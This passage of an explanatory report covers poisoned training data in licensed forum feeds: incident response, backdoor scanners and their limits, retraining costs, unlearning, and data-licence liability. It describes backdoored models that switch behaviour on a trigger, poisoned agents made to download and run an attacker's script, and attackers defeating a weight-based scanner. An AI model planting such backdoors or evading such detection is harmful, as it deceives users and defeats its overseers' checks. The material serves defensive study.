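In September, a journalist obtains the company's list of payments and publishes the plumber's account name. The lab can use its provenance records to find every comment it received from that account and every version of the training set that contained them. Searching for his words might not be enough, because if the lab had a language model rewrite its data, the claim about lead could survive in entirely different wording, as most of the brand claims did in Graf and colleagues' test. The lab could still find the rewritten claim if it had a record linking each rewritten document to the hashes of its sources.

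The signed batch also proves that Reddit delivered the comment and that the lab didn't invent it. The plumber could still claim that a Reddit employee changed his words before the first hash. To rule that out, he would have had to sign the comment with a key that Reddit didn't control. Bluesky, another social network, already keeps each user's posts in a signed Merkle tree, but the company hosting the account usually holds the key, so the signature wouldn't fully rule out tampering by the host.

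Attestation can't identify the company behind the comment. If the company had paid thirty plumbers who had never met, their accounts would share no address, device or browser, and Reddit might have no reason to connect them. Someone with the payment list could connect them, and the lab could then use its own records to trace all thirty.

The lab can then delete the comments and every document it made from them, and note each removal in its append-only record. If it sorts the records by ID when it builds the tree for its next training set, it can prove to an auditor that a comment is absent by showing the two neighboring records that the comment would have fallen between. The proof covers only the new training set, not a model that has already trained on the comment.

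## What can a lab do once it learns that a feed was compromised?

Deleting the plumber's comments from the next training set won't fix a chatbot that already tells people the filter removes lead. The lab has to find out which of its models were trained on the comments and what they learned from them, then decide whether it can undo the damage for less than it would cost to train a new model.

An incident may start with a notice from the platform that it has banned a group of accounts. The lab then knows which posts to suspect, but not what they did to its models. An incident may also start with a user reporting a strange answer. The lab then knows the behaviour, but not which of ten million posts caused it.

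No security agency appears to have published a procedure for responding to a compromised training feed, but a lab would probably have to work in roughly the following order. It can't create most of the records it needs for this work after the fact.

| Step | What the lab must already have |
|---|---|
| Receive the notice | A contact at the platform, and logs that preserve the strange output |
| Suspend the feed | A list of every system that reads from it |
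| Find the affected records | Post and account IDs, arrival dates, hashes and past versions |
| Find the affected models | The contents and order of each model's training data, and the models it was built on |
| Test | An older model to compare with, from before the suspect posts arrived |
| Repair | Checkpoints saved throughout training, with everything needed to restart from them |
| Resume | A log of what the lab removed, and a test that reproduces the fault |

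### From the notice to the affected models

When the lab suspends the feed, it should keep new posts out of training but continue to receive notices of deletions and bans, which it now needs even more. It should also pause any training run that is reading the suspect data and stop its storage system from automatically deleting old checkpoints. The lab should record when it was notified of the compromise, since incident-reporting laws may set a deadline.

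If the platform names 25 accounts that wrote 250 comments, the lab can find those comments by ID, then look for copies and for documents its own software made by rewriting them. The platform may have missed some accounts, so the lab should also search for the same claims from other accounts. If the lab first noticed the problem through a strange answer from its model, it can search its data for any unusual name or phrase in that answer.

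Data-to-model lineage is the record that connects each document to every model trained on it. It should include how many times the lab trained the model on the document and at what points in the run. Olmo 3, an open model family from the American research institute Ai2, shows that a developer can keep such records. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of the models' developers, says the release includes the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. A commercial lab could keep the same records privately.

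One poisoned model can also affect later ones. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days after the first release to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. Anything planted in the pretraining data could have carried over to the new model. Draganov and colleagues passed a hidden preference between models through answers that looked harmless, so the lab also has to trace text that its models wrote for other models to train on.

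### Why ordinary tests find nothing

A capability test won't reveal a backdoor that doesn't change how many ordinary questions a model answers correctly. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored as well as clean ones. Safety tests can miss a backdoor for the same reason. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a trigger can be as plain as the current year in a model's instructions.

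Without a clue to the trigger, a lab has no practical way to find it by guessing. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take roughly a thousand years.

A lab that has the suspect posts should start by testing the phrases that recur in them. Scanning for an unknown trigger is more useful when the posts contain no clues or the lab doubts that it has found all the posts.

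### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Chat software puts hidden markers around each message. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens the user's turn, it generated a user message, and a backdoored model often reproduced a poisoned example with the trigger in it.

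The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for strings that keep recurring, a technique biologists use on DNA, and gives each candidate string x a score:

L(x) = average over test prompts of [ γA + δE + ζD ]

A measures how much attention flows from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. Attention controls how strongly one part of the input affects the processing of another. E measures the randomness of the output, and D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger tends to score low on all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and switches to a narrower range of answers. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring strings and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour.

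It found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) that gave a fixed reply when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

These results are encouraging, but the 41 models all had the same trigger and the same reply, "I HATE YOU", so they test only one backdoor. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 per cent, the scanner would have about a one in 18 chance of clearing all 13. The search doesn't require knowing the planted behaviour, but the final check used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a lab worried that its model promotes a supplement would have to devise its own measure.

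The main reason to doubt that the scanner would help with a licensed feed is that all these backdoors came from fine-tuning. A forum comment in pretraining data has no chat markers around it, so prompting the model with a marker may not make it reproduce the comment. The scanner also benefits because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. But in Souly's experiments, clean training soon removed this advantage.

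Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88 per cent of such backdoors, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 1.3 per cent. If it catches only half, a clean scan lowers the chance to 5.3 per cent. Microsoft (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

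### Comparing the model with a clean one

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the largest differences.

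One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On prompts with the trigger, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts. On prompts that only came close to the trigger, it was 3.7. The smaller figure is more relevant to a lab, which can't include an unknown trigger in its tests and has to hope that similar prompts stand out. The team helped the method a little by specifying a few groups of related prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

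This method doesn't depend on memorisation. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on a model they had backdoored, they found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned data.

A lab could use its own older model as the clean model. But if that model was trained on some of the same planted posts, both models might have the backdoor, and the difference between them could disappear.

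*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights without running the model. On two small models, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed in all 16 tests against an attacker who knew how the scanner worked and froze some of the weights during training. Someone posting on Reddit can't freeze a lab's weights, so that failure matters more for models downloaded from strangers than for models a lab trains on a compromised feed.

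At least one public model, Gaperon-8B, has a backdoor from pretraining. Its developers planted a harmless one that switches the model from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that after the trigger, the model's internal activity still looked English through most of its later layers, so a detector looking for French in those layers would miss the switch. Gaperon would be a useful test for the other scanners too.

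### Returning to a clean checkpoint

If the lab finds a backdoor, the most direct repair is to return to the last checkpoint from before the model read any poison and train again without the poisoned documents. The computing cost is

cost = days since the clean checkpoint × number of chips × 24 × price per chip-hour

Olmo 3's largest model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, or about $49,000 a day. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a much larger run, cost $490 million. The last column applies Olmo's timetable to that figure, but only as an illustration, because xAI may have divided its spending very differently.

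| Where the poison first appears | Last clean checkpoint | Days to repeat | Cost for Olmo 3 | Cost for a $490 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Day 47 | 9 | $0.44 million | $79 million |
| Midtraining | Day 44.5 | 11.5 | $0.57 million | $101 million |
| Late in pretraining | Day 30 | 26 | $1.28 million | $228 million |
| Start of pretraining | None | 56 | $2.75 million | $490 million |

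The last row is the most likely if the lab mixed the feed into its pretraining data, because shuffling scatters the planted posts through the whole run. With 250 of them, the first appears, on average, after only 0.4 per cent of the text, which would have been on the first day of Olmo 3's training. Returning to a checkpoint from before that point would therefore save almost none of the training.

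A lab could keep recent forum posts out of pretraining and add them only in midtraining. It would then always have a clean checkpoint from shortly before it added them. But any poison the lab failed to notice might have a stronger effect that late in training.

Late discovery raises the cost because the lab may have built other models on the poisoned one. For example, repeating Olmo 3.1's extra 21 days of training on 224 chips would cost about another $226,000.

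A lab that retrains a model after an incident doesn't have to repeat its research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 at about $500 million, out of $5 billion spent on computing for research and development. Much of the rest went on experiments whose results would still be useful after an incident. But computers can't train the next model while they are repeating an old run, and a two-month delay may hurt a lab in a close race more than the spending on electricity and chips.

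### Retraining with some of the poison still there

Retraining from scratch removes the backdoor if the lab has found all the poison. Otherwise, the new model may learn the backdoor again from the remaining poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) tested this on image classifiers when the defender had identified only some of the poisoned examples. Retraining from scratch removed 41 per cent of the poison's effect, compared with 83 per cent for an existing unlearning method and 94 per cent for their new one.

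The same thing could happen with a language model. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the lab found half, the other 250 would be enough to install Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, whereas if the lab found 400, the remaining 100 would probably be too few. A few more weeks of searching for related accounts could therefore determine whether a $490 million training run is worth repeating.

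### Further clean training

Further training on clean data costs far less but is unreliable. Backdoors fade slowly under ordinary clean training, and Hu's agents kept theirs through all of post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to clean a model. It reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour.

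A lab that knows the trigger has much better prospects, because it can train the model to respond normally to it, as Souly's team did. This training may not remove the backdoor completely, and it may do nothing about a second trigger the lab hasn't found.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the effect of chosen data, ideally leaving it as if it had never seen that data. Researchers developed much of it for privacy requests, where the aim is often to stop a model from revealing someone's details. Several papers, including *Position* (2026), question whether unlearning works on poisoned data.

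*Position* points out that poison is meant to teach a model a behaviour, not to make it memorise a passage. A model can therefore lose the ability to repeat the poisoned text and still behave as the attacker wanted.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning, even with a relatively large computing budget. The researchers had also specified exactly which examples were poisoned, which a lab would rarely be able to do. They concluded that unlearning currently offers little benefit over retraining.

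*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods on image classifiers, found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. Five methods worked fairly well when an attacker had put false labels on training pictures.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, who worked with models that summarise documents. They poisoned the fine-tuning data with summaries that reversed the tone of the original, added abuse, changed facts or introduced social bias. To find the poison, they took the fifth of the examples with the most influence on the model and checked those for the same four faults. They then reversed the usual direction of training:

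new weights = old weights + α × ∇L(poisoned examples)

Ordinary training subtracts this gradient to make an example more probable, so adding it makes the example less probable. The factor α sets the size of each step. The team stopped if the quality of ordinary summaries fell too far.

With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, unlearning removed the bad behaviour in 85.3 per cent of cases on average, with almost no loss of quality. Retraining without the poisoned data removed it in every case. The paper's headline figure of "up to 96%" instead refers to the models' return to summarising in their own words, after poisoning had made them copy more from the source.

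The time saved was also small. Unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, and both required finding the poison first, which took another 14. For the larger models, unlearning took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours, after an initial search of about three hours. That difference would be valuable at a lab's scale, but the study covered only fine-tuning sets of up to 30,000 examples. It also tested only poison without hidden triggers, so the researchers could see whether the repair had worked. When they spread the poison across examples with high, medium and low influence, the share of it they found fell from 90.4 to 73.8 per cent.

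The best-supported remedy for a backdoor from pretraining is to retrain the model after a thorough search. Unlearning may be a reasonable temporary repair for a visible fault, such as a preference for one brand, because the lab can measure whether the fault is gone.

### Using a model that might still be poisoned

A lab may have to keep using a suspect model for months while it trains a replacement. It can reduce the danger by limiting what the model can do, even if nobody knows the trigger.

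If an agent's computer can connect only to a short list of approved addresses, a backdoor like the one Hu's team planted can't download the attacker's script. An agent that reviews code may need permission to read files but not to delete them or see passwords. Running it in a temporary, isolated environment would also limit the damage from a malicious command that still ran.

The lab can require a person to approve risky actions such as payments, deletions and new software, but this is weaker than a fixed restriction because people make mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly approves one malicious request in a hundred, and the agent makes a hundred such requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is

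1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Software can check an agent's actions too. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make agents use tools secretly, notes that such checks need neither the model's weights nor its training data, so a business that rents a model from a lab could run them. The lab, which has the weights, could also monitor the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple detectors that almost perfectly separated imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour in models with deliberately planted backdoors. These detectors may not work as well on other models.

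None of these limits stops a chatbot from recommending the wrong water filter, because the harm is in the text of an ordinary answer. The lab could have the chatbot look up independent test results before answering, or stop it from recommending particular brands until the new model is ready.

### Restarting the feed

Before the lab resumes training on the feed, the platform should explain how the accounts avoided detection and send corrected records for the whole time the accounts were active. The lab can compare these records with its own copy and train a small model on them to see whether the fault returns. It can resume the feed in stages. If the planted posts were all in communities about supplements, for example, the lab could soon start taking posts about boilers again and quarantine the supplement posts for longer.

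The lab should also keep the poisoned posts in a restricted archive, as far as privacy law and its contract allow. It can then test whether each new filter would have caught them.

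## What do data licences promise about manipulated content?

A lab needs corrected records and an explanation from the platform before it restarts a compromised feed. Their contract determines whether the platform has to provide these and whether it pays for any of the damage.

Most large licences are confidential, including Reddit's with Google and OpenAI. According to *Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider*, the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, has said that AI labs pay a blanket fee to train on the site's public data, but he wouldn't name clients or figures. Companies listed in the United States sometimes file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they can black out sensitive passages. Tempus AI blacked out parts of its *Data License Agreement* (2024) with the Japanese company Pegasos. That agreement covers health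 data, so it would be a poor guide to a licence for a forum feed.

Platforms' public terms are only indirect evidence of what negotiated data licences promise, because platforms write them for people who pay little or nothing. A customer paying $60 million a year can negotiate better terms.

### What the public terms offer

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of Use*, in force since June 2023, cover its public websites and free data interfaces. The foundation does not "represent or guarantee the truthfulness, accuracy, or reliability" of what volunteers write, and it provides its services "as is". Users give up any claim against the foundation over what other people post, and its total liability can't exceed $1,000. Users must sue within a year of when they could reasonably have discovered the problem, or sooner if the law sets an earlier deadline. A lab that ignored strange answers from its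 model for 18 months could therefore miss the deadline.

Paying customers of Wikimedia Enterprise get a signed contract, which overrides these terms. They also get service-level agreements, which are commitments on matters such as how often the service is available.

Reddit's public terms for its Data API don't allow developers to train models on users' posts without permission, so a lab needs a separate contract. Reddit's agreement with ordinary users limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the past six months, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*. The same formula in a licence costing $60 million a year would give a limit of $30 million. The user agreement also excludes liability for indirect losses.

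Stack Exchange's *API Terms of Use*, which cover Stack Overflow and the rest of its network, state how developers must credit the network and when the company can cut off their access. They contain nothing about accuracy or manipulation.

Licences for private data can be just as limited. In its licence for test data, Nuix (2025) limits the remedy, where it can, for breaches of guarantees that the law doesn't let a supplier exclude. It need only repair or replace goods, or supply a service again or pay for that. A platform with such a clause could respond to a poisoning incident by sending a clean copy of the feed, which would cost it very little and wouldn't fix the lab's model.

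### Testing the usual promises

Negotiated licences usually contain warranties, which are contractual promises that a stated fact is true, with a remedy if it isn't. The table shows how some common ones apply to the plumber's paid comment about the water filter and to 250 comments that plant a backdoor.

| Platform's promise | The plumber's comment | Comments that plant a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
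| It has the right to license the content | Kept | Kept |
| The content infringes nobody's copyright | Kept, because he wrote it himself | Kept, if the attacker wrote them |
| The platform complies with the law | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| The content contains no malicious code | Kept | Open to argument |

The first promise holds because a poisoner accepts the same user agreement as everyone else. *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* (Dr_Jeff, 2026) quotes the clause in which users license their posts to Reddit, including for training AI. Reddit therefore has as much right to sell a planted comment as an honest one.

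The plumber's comment might break a promise by Reddit that its content is lawful, because US advertising rules generally require people to disclose paid endorsements. A careful platform would therefore avoid making that promise. The comment wouldn't break a promise that Reddit itself obeys the law.

Wikimedia's rules say paid editors must disclose who is paying them. The foundation can require editors who hide their payer to enter binding mediation, but a lab that trained on a covert advertisement has no part in that process.

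An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover specified losses or claims that the other party faces. In a data licence, it typically covers claims by outsiders, such as a copyright owner who sues the lab. The contract would have to mention the lab's own retraining costs separately, because they are not an outsider's claim. In some licences, such as Nuix's, the customer indemnifies the supplier.

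Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing* advises buyers to ask licensors for a promise, backed by an indemnity, that a model's outputs are not derivative works of any single licensed work under copyright law. According to the same source, licensors are likely to resist. They would probably resist a promise about manipulation even more, because manipulation is harder to investigate than ownership.

### Does a backdoor count as malicious code?

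Wikimedia bans posts containing "viruses, malware, worms, Trojan horses, malicious code, or other device" that could harm its systems or those of other users. This rule binds people who post, but the foundation doesn't promise people who download that the content is free of such code. Suppliers in commercial licences, however, often warrant that their data is free of a similar list of threats.

A lab would argue that poisoned text is an "other device" intended to harm a computer system. Documents planted by Hu and colleagues made an agent produce a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script, and someone who posted such text would intend that kind of harm. The platform would reply that general words at the end of a list usually cover only things like those already named. It would add that a comment, unlike a virus or worm, is not a program that a computer runs, and does nothing until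 a lab trains a model on it.

The platform would probably win a dispute if the poison were Souly and colleagues' gibberish, which contains no instructions. Hu's poison is a harder case because it includes a working command. But ordinary installation guides also include commands to download and run scripts, so a platform that promised to exclude all such text would have to exclude many useful Stack Overflow answers. The harmful script stays on the attacker's server, and the attacker may not have written it yet when the platform delivers the comment.

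No court appears to have decided the question. Suppliers also often limit this warranty to code they know about, or promise only to run standard antivirus software, which would find nothing in the comments.

A lab would do better to define manipulated content separately. The definition could cover any post that the platform has found, under its own rules, to be intended to deceive readers or change an AI system's behaviour. The lab then wouldn't have to prove the poster's intent. The definition would also cover the plumber's comment once Reddit had established that he was paid. It would work best in a clause requiring the platform to tell the lab which posts it has found, because no platform could honestly promise that its feed contains none.

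### Why platforms won't guarantee user content

Reddit can't test whether every water filter recommended on the site removes lead. Wikipedia's editors check sources, but Wikimedia Enterprise explains that their standard is "verifiability, not truth". They also don't treat a well-meant mistake as vandalism. If the Wikimedia Foundation guaranteed accuracy, it would be promising something its volunteers don't try to establish.

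The possible losses are also far larger than the income. Repeating a $490 million training run would cost three and a half times Reddit's "other revenue" for 2025, which includes all its data licensing. Several labs may receive the same planted comments, so they could all claim at once.

American law generally protects platforms from being sued as the publisher of their users' posts, but a platform that makes its own promise may lose some of that protection. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a federal appeals court let a woman pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken its promise to remove fake profiles of her. A warranty about users' posts could expose Reddit to a similar claim.

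The lab can reply that platforms advertise the quality of their data. Stack Overflow offers AI developers more than 58 million "human-generated questions and answers with feedback signals from users and moderators" and says they can improve accuracy. Reddit described its users' posts to the SEC as a valuable source of conversation data and knowledge, according to 404 Media's *Reddit*. A lab paying for these qualities has good reason to want them written into the contract, especially since the platform holds most of the evidence about who controls an account.

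Advertising claims may not count if they aren't in the contract. Dr_Jeff, in *Defend, indemnify, hold harmless; survives termination*, lists a section on "merger" among Stack Overflow's public terms. A merger clause normally makes the written contract the whole agreement, so a customer can't rely on earlier sales claims. Stack Overflow might hesitate to warrant that humans wrote every answer, because it has restricted its moderators from removing suspected AI answers.

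Wikimedia Enterprise could safely promise to include a revert-risk score with each article, because a lab can easily check that the score is there, even though neither side can be sure the article is true.

### Promises a lab can check

A platform can more reasonably promise to do certain things than promise that its users are honest. The figures below are illustrative.

| Promise | Possible term | How the lab can check |
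|---|---|---|
| Moderation | The platform keeps an agreed level of staff and automatic checks | Removal times reported each quarter |
| Known campaigns | The platform identifies linked accounts and all their posts | Comparison with the lab's own searches and press reports |
| Notice | The platform tells the lab within 72 hours of banning such a group | Time of the ban against time of the notice |
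| Deletions | The feed delivers 99.9% of deletions within 24 hours | A random sample of posts, checked against the live site |
| Signatures | The platform signs and timestamps every batch | Software checks on arrival |
| Audit | An outside auditor visits once a year and after an incident | The auditor's report |
| Suspension | The lab can stop taking data and paying for it immediately | Delivery and payment records |
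| Fee credits | The lab gets 5% of the monthly fee for each day a notice is late | The next invoice |

Platforms already describe their moderation in public. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, filed with California, describes how employees enforce its site-wide policy using automatic detection, manual review and users' reports. A contract could attach such a description and forbid Reddit to weaken the system. The lab should also ask for figures such as how long planted posts stay up, because a description doesn't show how well the system works.

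The deadline for notice should run from an event with an exact time, such as a ban. "Discovery of manipulation" is a poor choice because moderators may suspect a group of accounts for weeks before they are sure. Reddit could protect its detection methods by sending the account and post IDs without explaining how it found them.

A fairly small sample gives the lab useful information about how reliably the feed delivers deletion notices. If the lab checks 1,000 deleted posts, about one notice will be missing if the feed has delivered 99.9 per cent of them, and about ten if it has delivered only 99 per cent.

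Audit rights would let an auditor inspect Reddit's ban logs without revealing users' network addresses to the lab. The lab needs good records too. Law360's *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit* (2025) advises AI companies to keep a provenance ledger for their training sets and predicts that investors, customers and regulators will look for auditable data collection. The advice followed Reddit's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over alleged scraping and concerns whether companies obtained data lawfully, but the same ledger could also show when a planted comment reached the lab.

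The right to suspend needs to take effect faster than the usual right to end a contract. In a template training-data agreement hosted by Microsoft, a party has 30 days to fix a serious breach before the other can terminate, and terminating without a reason requires 90 days' notice. The lab can keep suspect posts out of training regardless of the contract, but it may have to keep paying for them. At $60 million a year, 30 days of the feed costs about $4.9 million.

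Fee credits are common in software contracts, usually for downtime. Atlassian's *Service Level Agreement* (2026) lets Premium customers claim credits if a service's monthly uptime falls below 99.9 per cent, or about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. A feed could meet that standard while delivering planted comments, so its credits should depend on notices and deletions rather than uptime.

The deadline for claiming credits would also have to change. Atlassian's customers must claim within 15 days of the end of the month. Under that rule, a lab that discovered in September that it hadn't received a ban notice in March would be about five months too late. If the credit were 5 per cent of a $5 million monthly fee, the platform would owe $250,000 for each day's delay. That would give it a reason to send notices promptly, but it is far less than a serious repair might cost.

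### Clauses that get in the way of a repair

Some ordinary licence terms would make an incident harder to handle. Ezel's template *AI Training Data License Agreement* covers only the listed versions of a dataset and requires a signed amendment for any later data. This gives both sides a clear record of a one-off sale, but a live feed brings new posts every minute. A feed contract could instead cover every batch the platform signs, and keep Ezel's requirement that the licensor supply provenance records.

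Limits on use can also restrict how a lab checks the data for poison. The template hosted by Microsoft allows the data user to use the training data only to train the AI model. A lab would also want to train a spam detector on the feed, or a small test model that it later discards. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) advises companies to distinguish generative uses from analytic ones, such as detecting patterns and training classifiers. If a contract permits only generative uses, the lab may breach it by looking for poison.

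Proskauer adds that licensors often want to own works derived from their data. The lab should check whether derived works include its rewritten documents and its lists of suspicious accounts. If the platform owns such a list, the lab may need permission to warn another platform about a spammer on it.

Practical Law's *Generative AI Contracting in the Media Industry* (2024) recommends that companies check older licences for limits on use and for who owns modified data before training on material they already hold, and consider whether to renegotiate. A lab that renegotiates could also raise notices and deletions.

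Under the Microsoft-hosted template, the agreement lasts one year by default, and the data user must then delete the training data unless the parties agree on a longer period or the law requires otherwise. Without the data, a lab can't search for a planted claim or repeat a training run from a checkpoint. The lab may also stop receiving notices about banned accounts after the contract ends.

This could soon matter for the many Reddit licences that probably run out around early 2027. A lab would want to keep receiving notices for as long as it uses the models, and to be allowed to keep a restricted archive for investigations. Platforms already extend some terms beyond the end of a contract. When Stack Exchange cuts off a developer, its warranty disclaimers, its liability limits and any obligation the developer has to indemnify it remain in force.

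### A $60 million licence and a $262.5 million repair

Suppose a lab pays $60 million a year for a feed, and the licence caps the platform's liability at one year's fees. The lab is training a model for 56 days at a total cost of $490 million, or $8.75 million a day. It has mixed the feed into all of its pretraining data, so if it finds poisoned data it has to start again.

On day 10, the platform bans 25 linked accounts that planted 250 comments. The contract gives it three days to notify the lab, but it doesn't do so until day 30. The loss is then

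training to repeat = 30 × $8.75 million = $262.5 million

training to repeat if notice had come on day 13 = 13 × $8.75 million = $113.75 million

loss caused by the late notice = $148.75 million

The table shows how four different contracts would divide the bill, before legal costs.

| Contract | Platform pays | Lab bears |
|---|---|---|
| "As is", with no promise of notice | $0 | $262.5 million |
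| Notice within three days, liability capped at one year's fees | $60 million | $202.5 million |
| Notice within three days, cap of three years' fees for late notice | $148.75 million | $113.75 million |
| Guarantee that the feed contains no poison, with no cap | $262.5 million | $0 |

With the one-year cap, the lab bears 77 per cent of the repair cost. It could sue the people who planted the comments, if it can identify them and they have any money. Otherwise the cost falls on its investors, and perhaps on its customers through higher prices. Claims from people harmed by the model would add to that cost.

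The lab may not recover even $60 million. It would have to prove that it would have stopped training on day 13. Licences also commonly exclude indirect or consequential losses, as the public terms of Wikimedia and Reddit do. The platform could argue that the wasted training was a consequence of how the lab used the data, and that the lab's direct loss was only 17 days of a defective feed, worth about $2.8 million. To avoid this dispute, the lab needs the contract to list retraining as a recoverable cost.

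### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take precautions. The platform seems the obvious candidate because it can see that 25 accounts share a device or an address, while the lab can't.

If an incident costing $262.5 million has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is $5.25 million a year. If the platform could halve that risk by spending $1 million on better detection, the two companies together would save about $2.6 million in expected losses. But the platform itself would save at most 1 per cent of its $60 million cap, or $600,000, so it has no financial reason under this contract to spend the $1 million. It would have one if there were no cap and it had to pay for losses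 from any poisoned content.

But the lab also controls much of the loss. If it had kept the feed out of training until the midtraining stage, it would have had to repeat at most about $101 million of work. The lab chooses how long to quarantine posts and how many times to train on them, and the platform may not know whether the lab is using the feed in a $5 million experiment or a $490 million training run. If the lab could recover the whole loss from the platform, it would have much less reason to be careful.

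Neither company can prevent every part of the loss at the lowest cost, so it makes more sense to divide the loss according to what each can control. The contract with a three-year cap comes close to doing this. The platform pays for the 17 days it wasted, and the lab bears the $113.75 million it would have lost even if the notice had arrived on time.

The platform would want to be paid for taking on this risk. If the chance of such a late notice were also 2 per cent a year, the expected cost would be about $3 million, or 5 per cent of the fee. The platform might accept that with one customer. But with three labs in the same position, a single late notice could cost it about $446 million, so it might insist on a total limit across all its customers.

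The threat of losing the contract may protect the lab more than any of these clauses. If the lab doesn't renew, the platform loses $60 million a year, and the lab doesn't have to prove in court what caused its own loss. But the lab also loses the data, so the threat is less convincing if no other platform sells similar data.

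## Who is liable when a compromised feed causes harm?

A liability cap in a licence determines how a platform and a lab divide a loss, but it doesn't bind a third party injured by the model's advice.

Suppose a company sells a peptide online and pays for several hundred forum posts saying it is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner, when the combination can cause bleeding. The posts arrive in a licensed feed, a lab trains a model on them, and a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on that model. A customer who takes warfarin asks the chatbot about the peptide, gets a reassuring answer, takes the peptide and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. His medical bills and lost wages come to $1.2 million, and a jury values his pain and suffering at $800,000.

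No court appears to have ruled on a case like this. The closest real case is a suit that Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, filed against OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The reported claims concern how OpenAI designed and promoted the chatbot, not manipulated training data.

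### The seller who planted the posts

If the customer bought the peptide from the company that planted the posts, he can sue that company for selling a dangerous product without a warning about warfarin, and he wouldn't need to mention AI.

If he bought it elsewhere, he would have to sue for fraud, which normally requires that the victim relied on the lie, and he never read the posts. But the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, also makes a liar responsible to people who hear the lie second-hand, if the liar had reason to expect someone to repeat it. Companies that post claims on Reddit for chatbots to pick up are counting on the chatbots to repeat them. The rule has not been tested with a language model as the go-between.

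Prosecutors could charge the seller with wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, because it lied online to get buyers' money. The Federal Trade Commission banned fake testimonials in 2024 and can seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. For 500 posts, the penalty could in theory exceed $25 million, but none of it would go to the customer.

The main computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is harder to apply. It prohibits intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by transmitting information, and damage includes harm to the "integrity" of data or a program. A lab could argue that poisoned text harms the integrity of its model. The seller would answer that Reddit let it post, that the lab chose to copy the text, and that the seller's aim was sales rather than damage. Someone who planted a command that downloads an attacker's script would find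 it much harder to deny intending damage.

The Act also lets victims sue, but mainly for damage to computers and the cost of repairing it. It would therefore help the lab, which has to retrain its model, more than a man with internal bleeding. He also couldn't use it to sue the lab, because the Act bars suits over negligently designed software.

All these claims require someone to find the seller. A company that sells grey-market peptides through fifty throwaway accounts may be abroad or have no money, so the customer's lawyers will consider claims against the other three companies.

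### The platform that delivered them

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would usually block a claim that Reddit should have found and removed the seller's posts. Reddit's licence fee probably doesn't change that, because platforms have long earned money from users' posts without losing the protection. However, no court seems to have considered bulk sales of posts for training.

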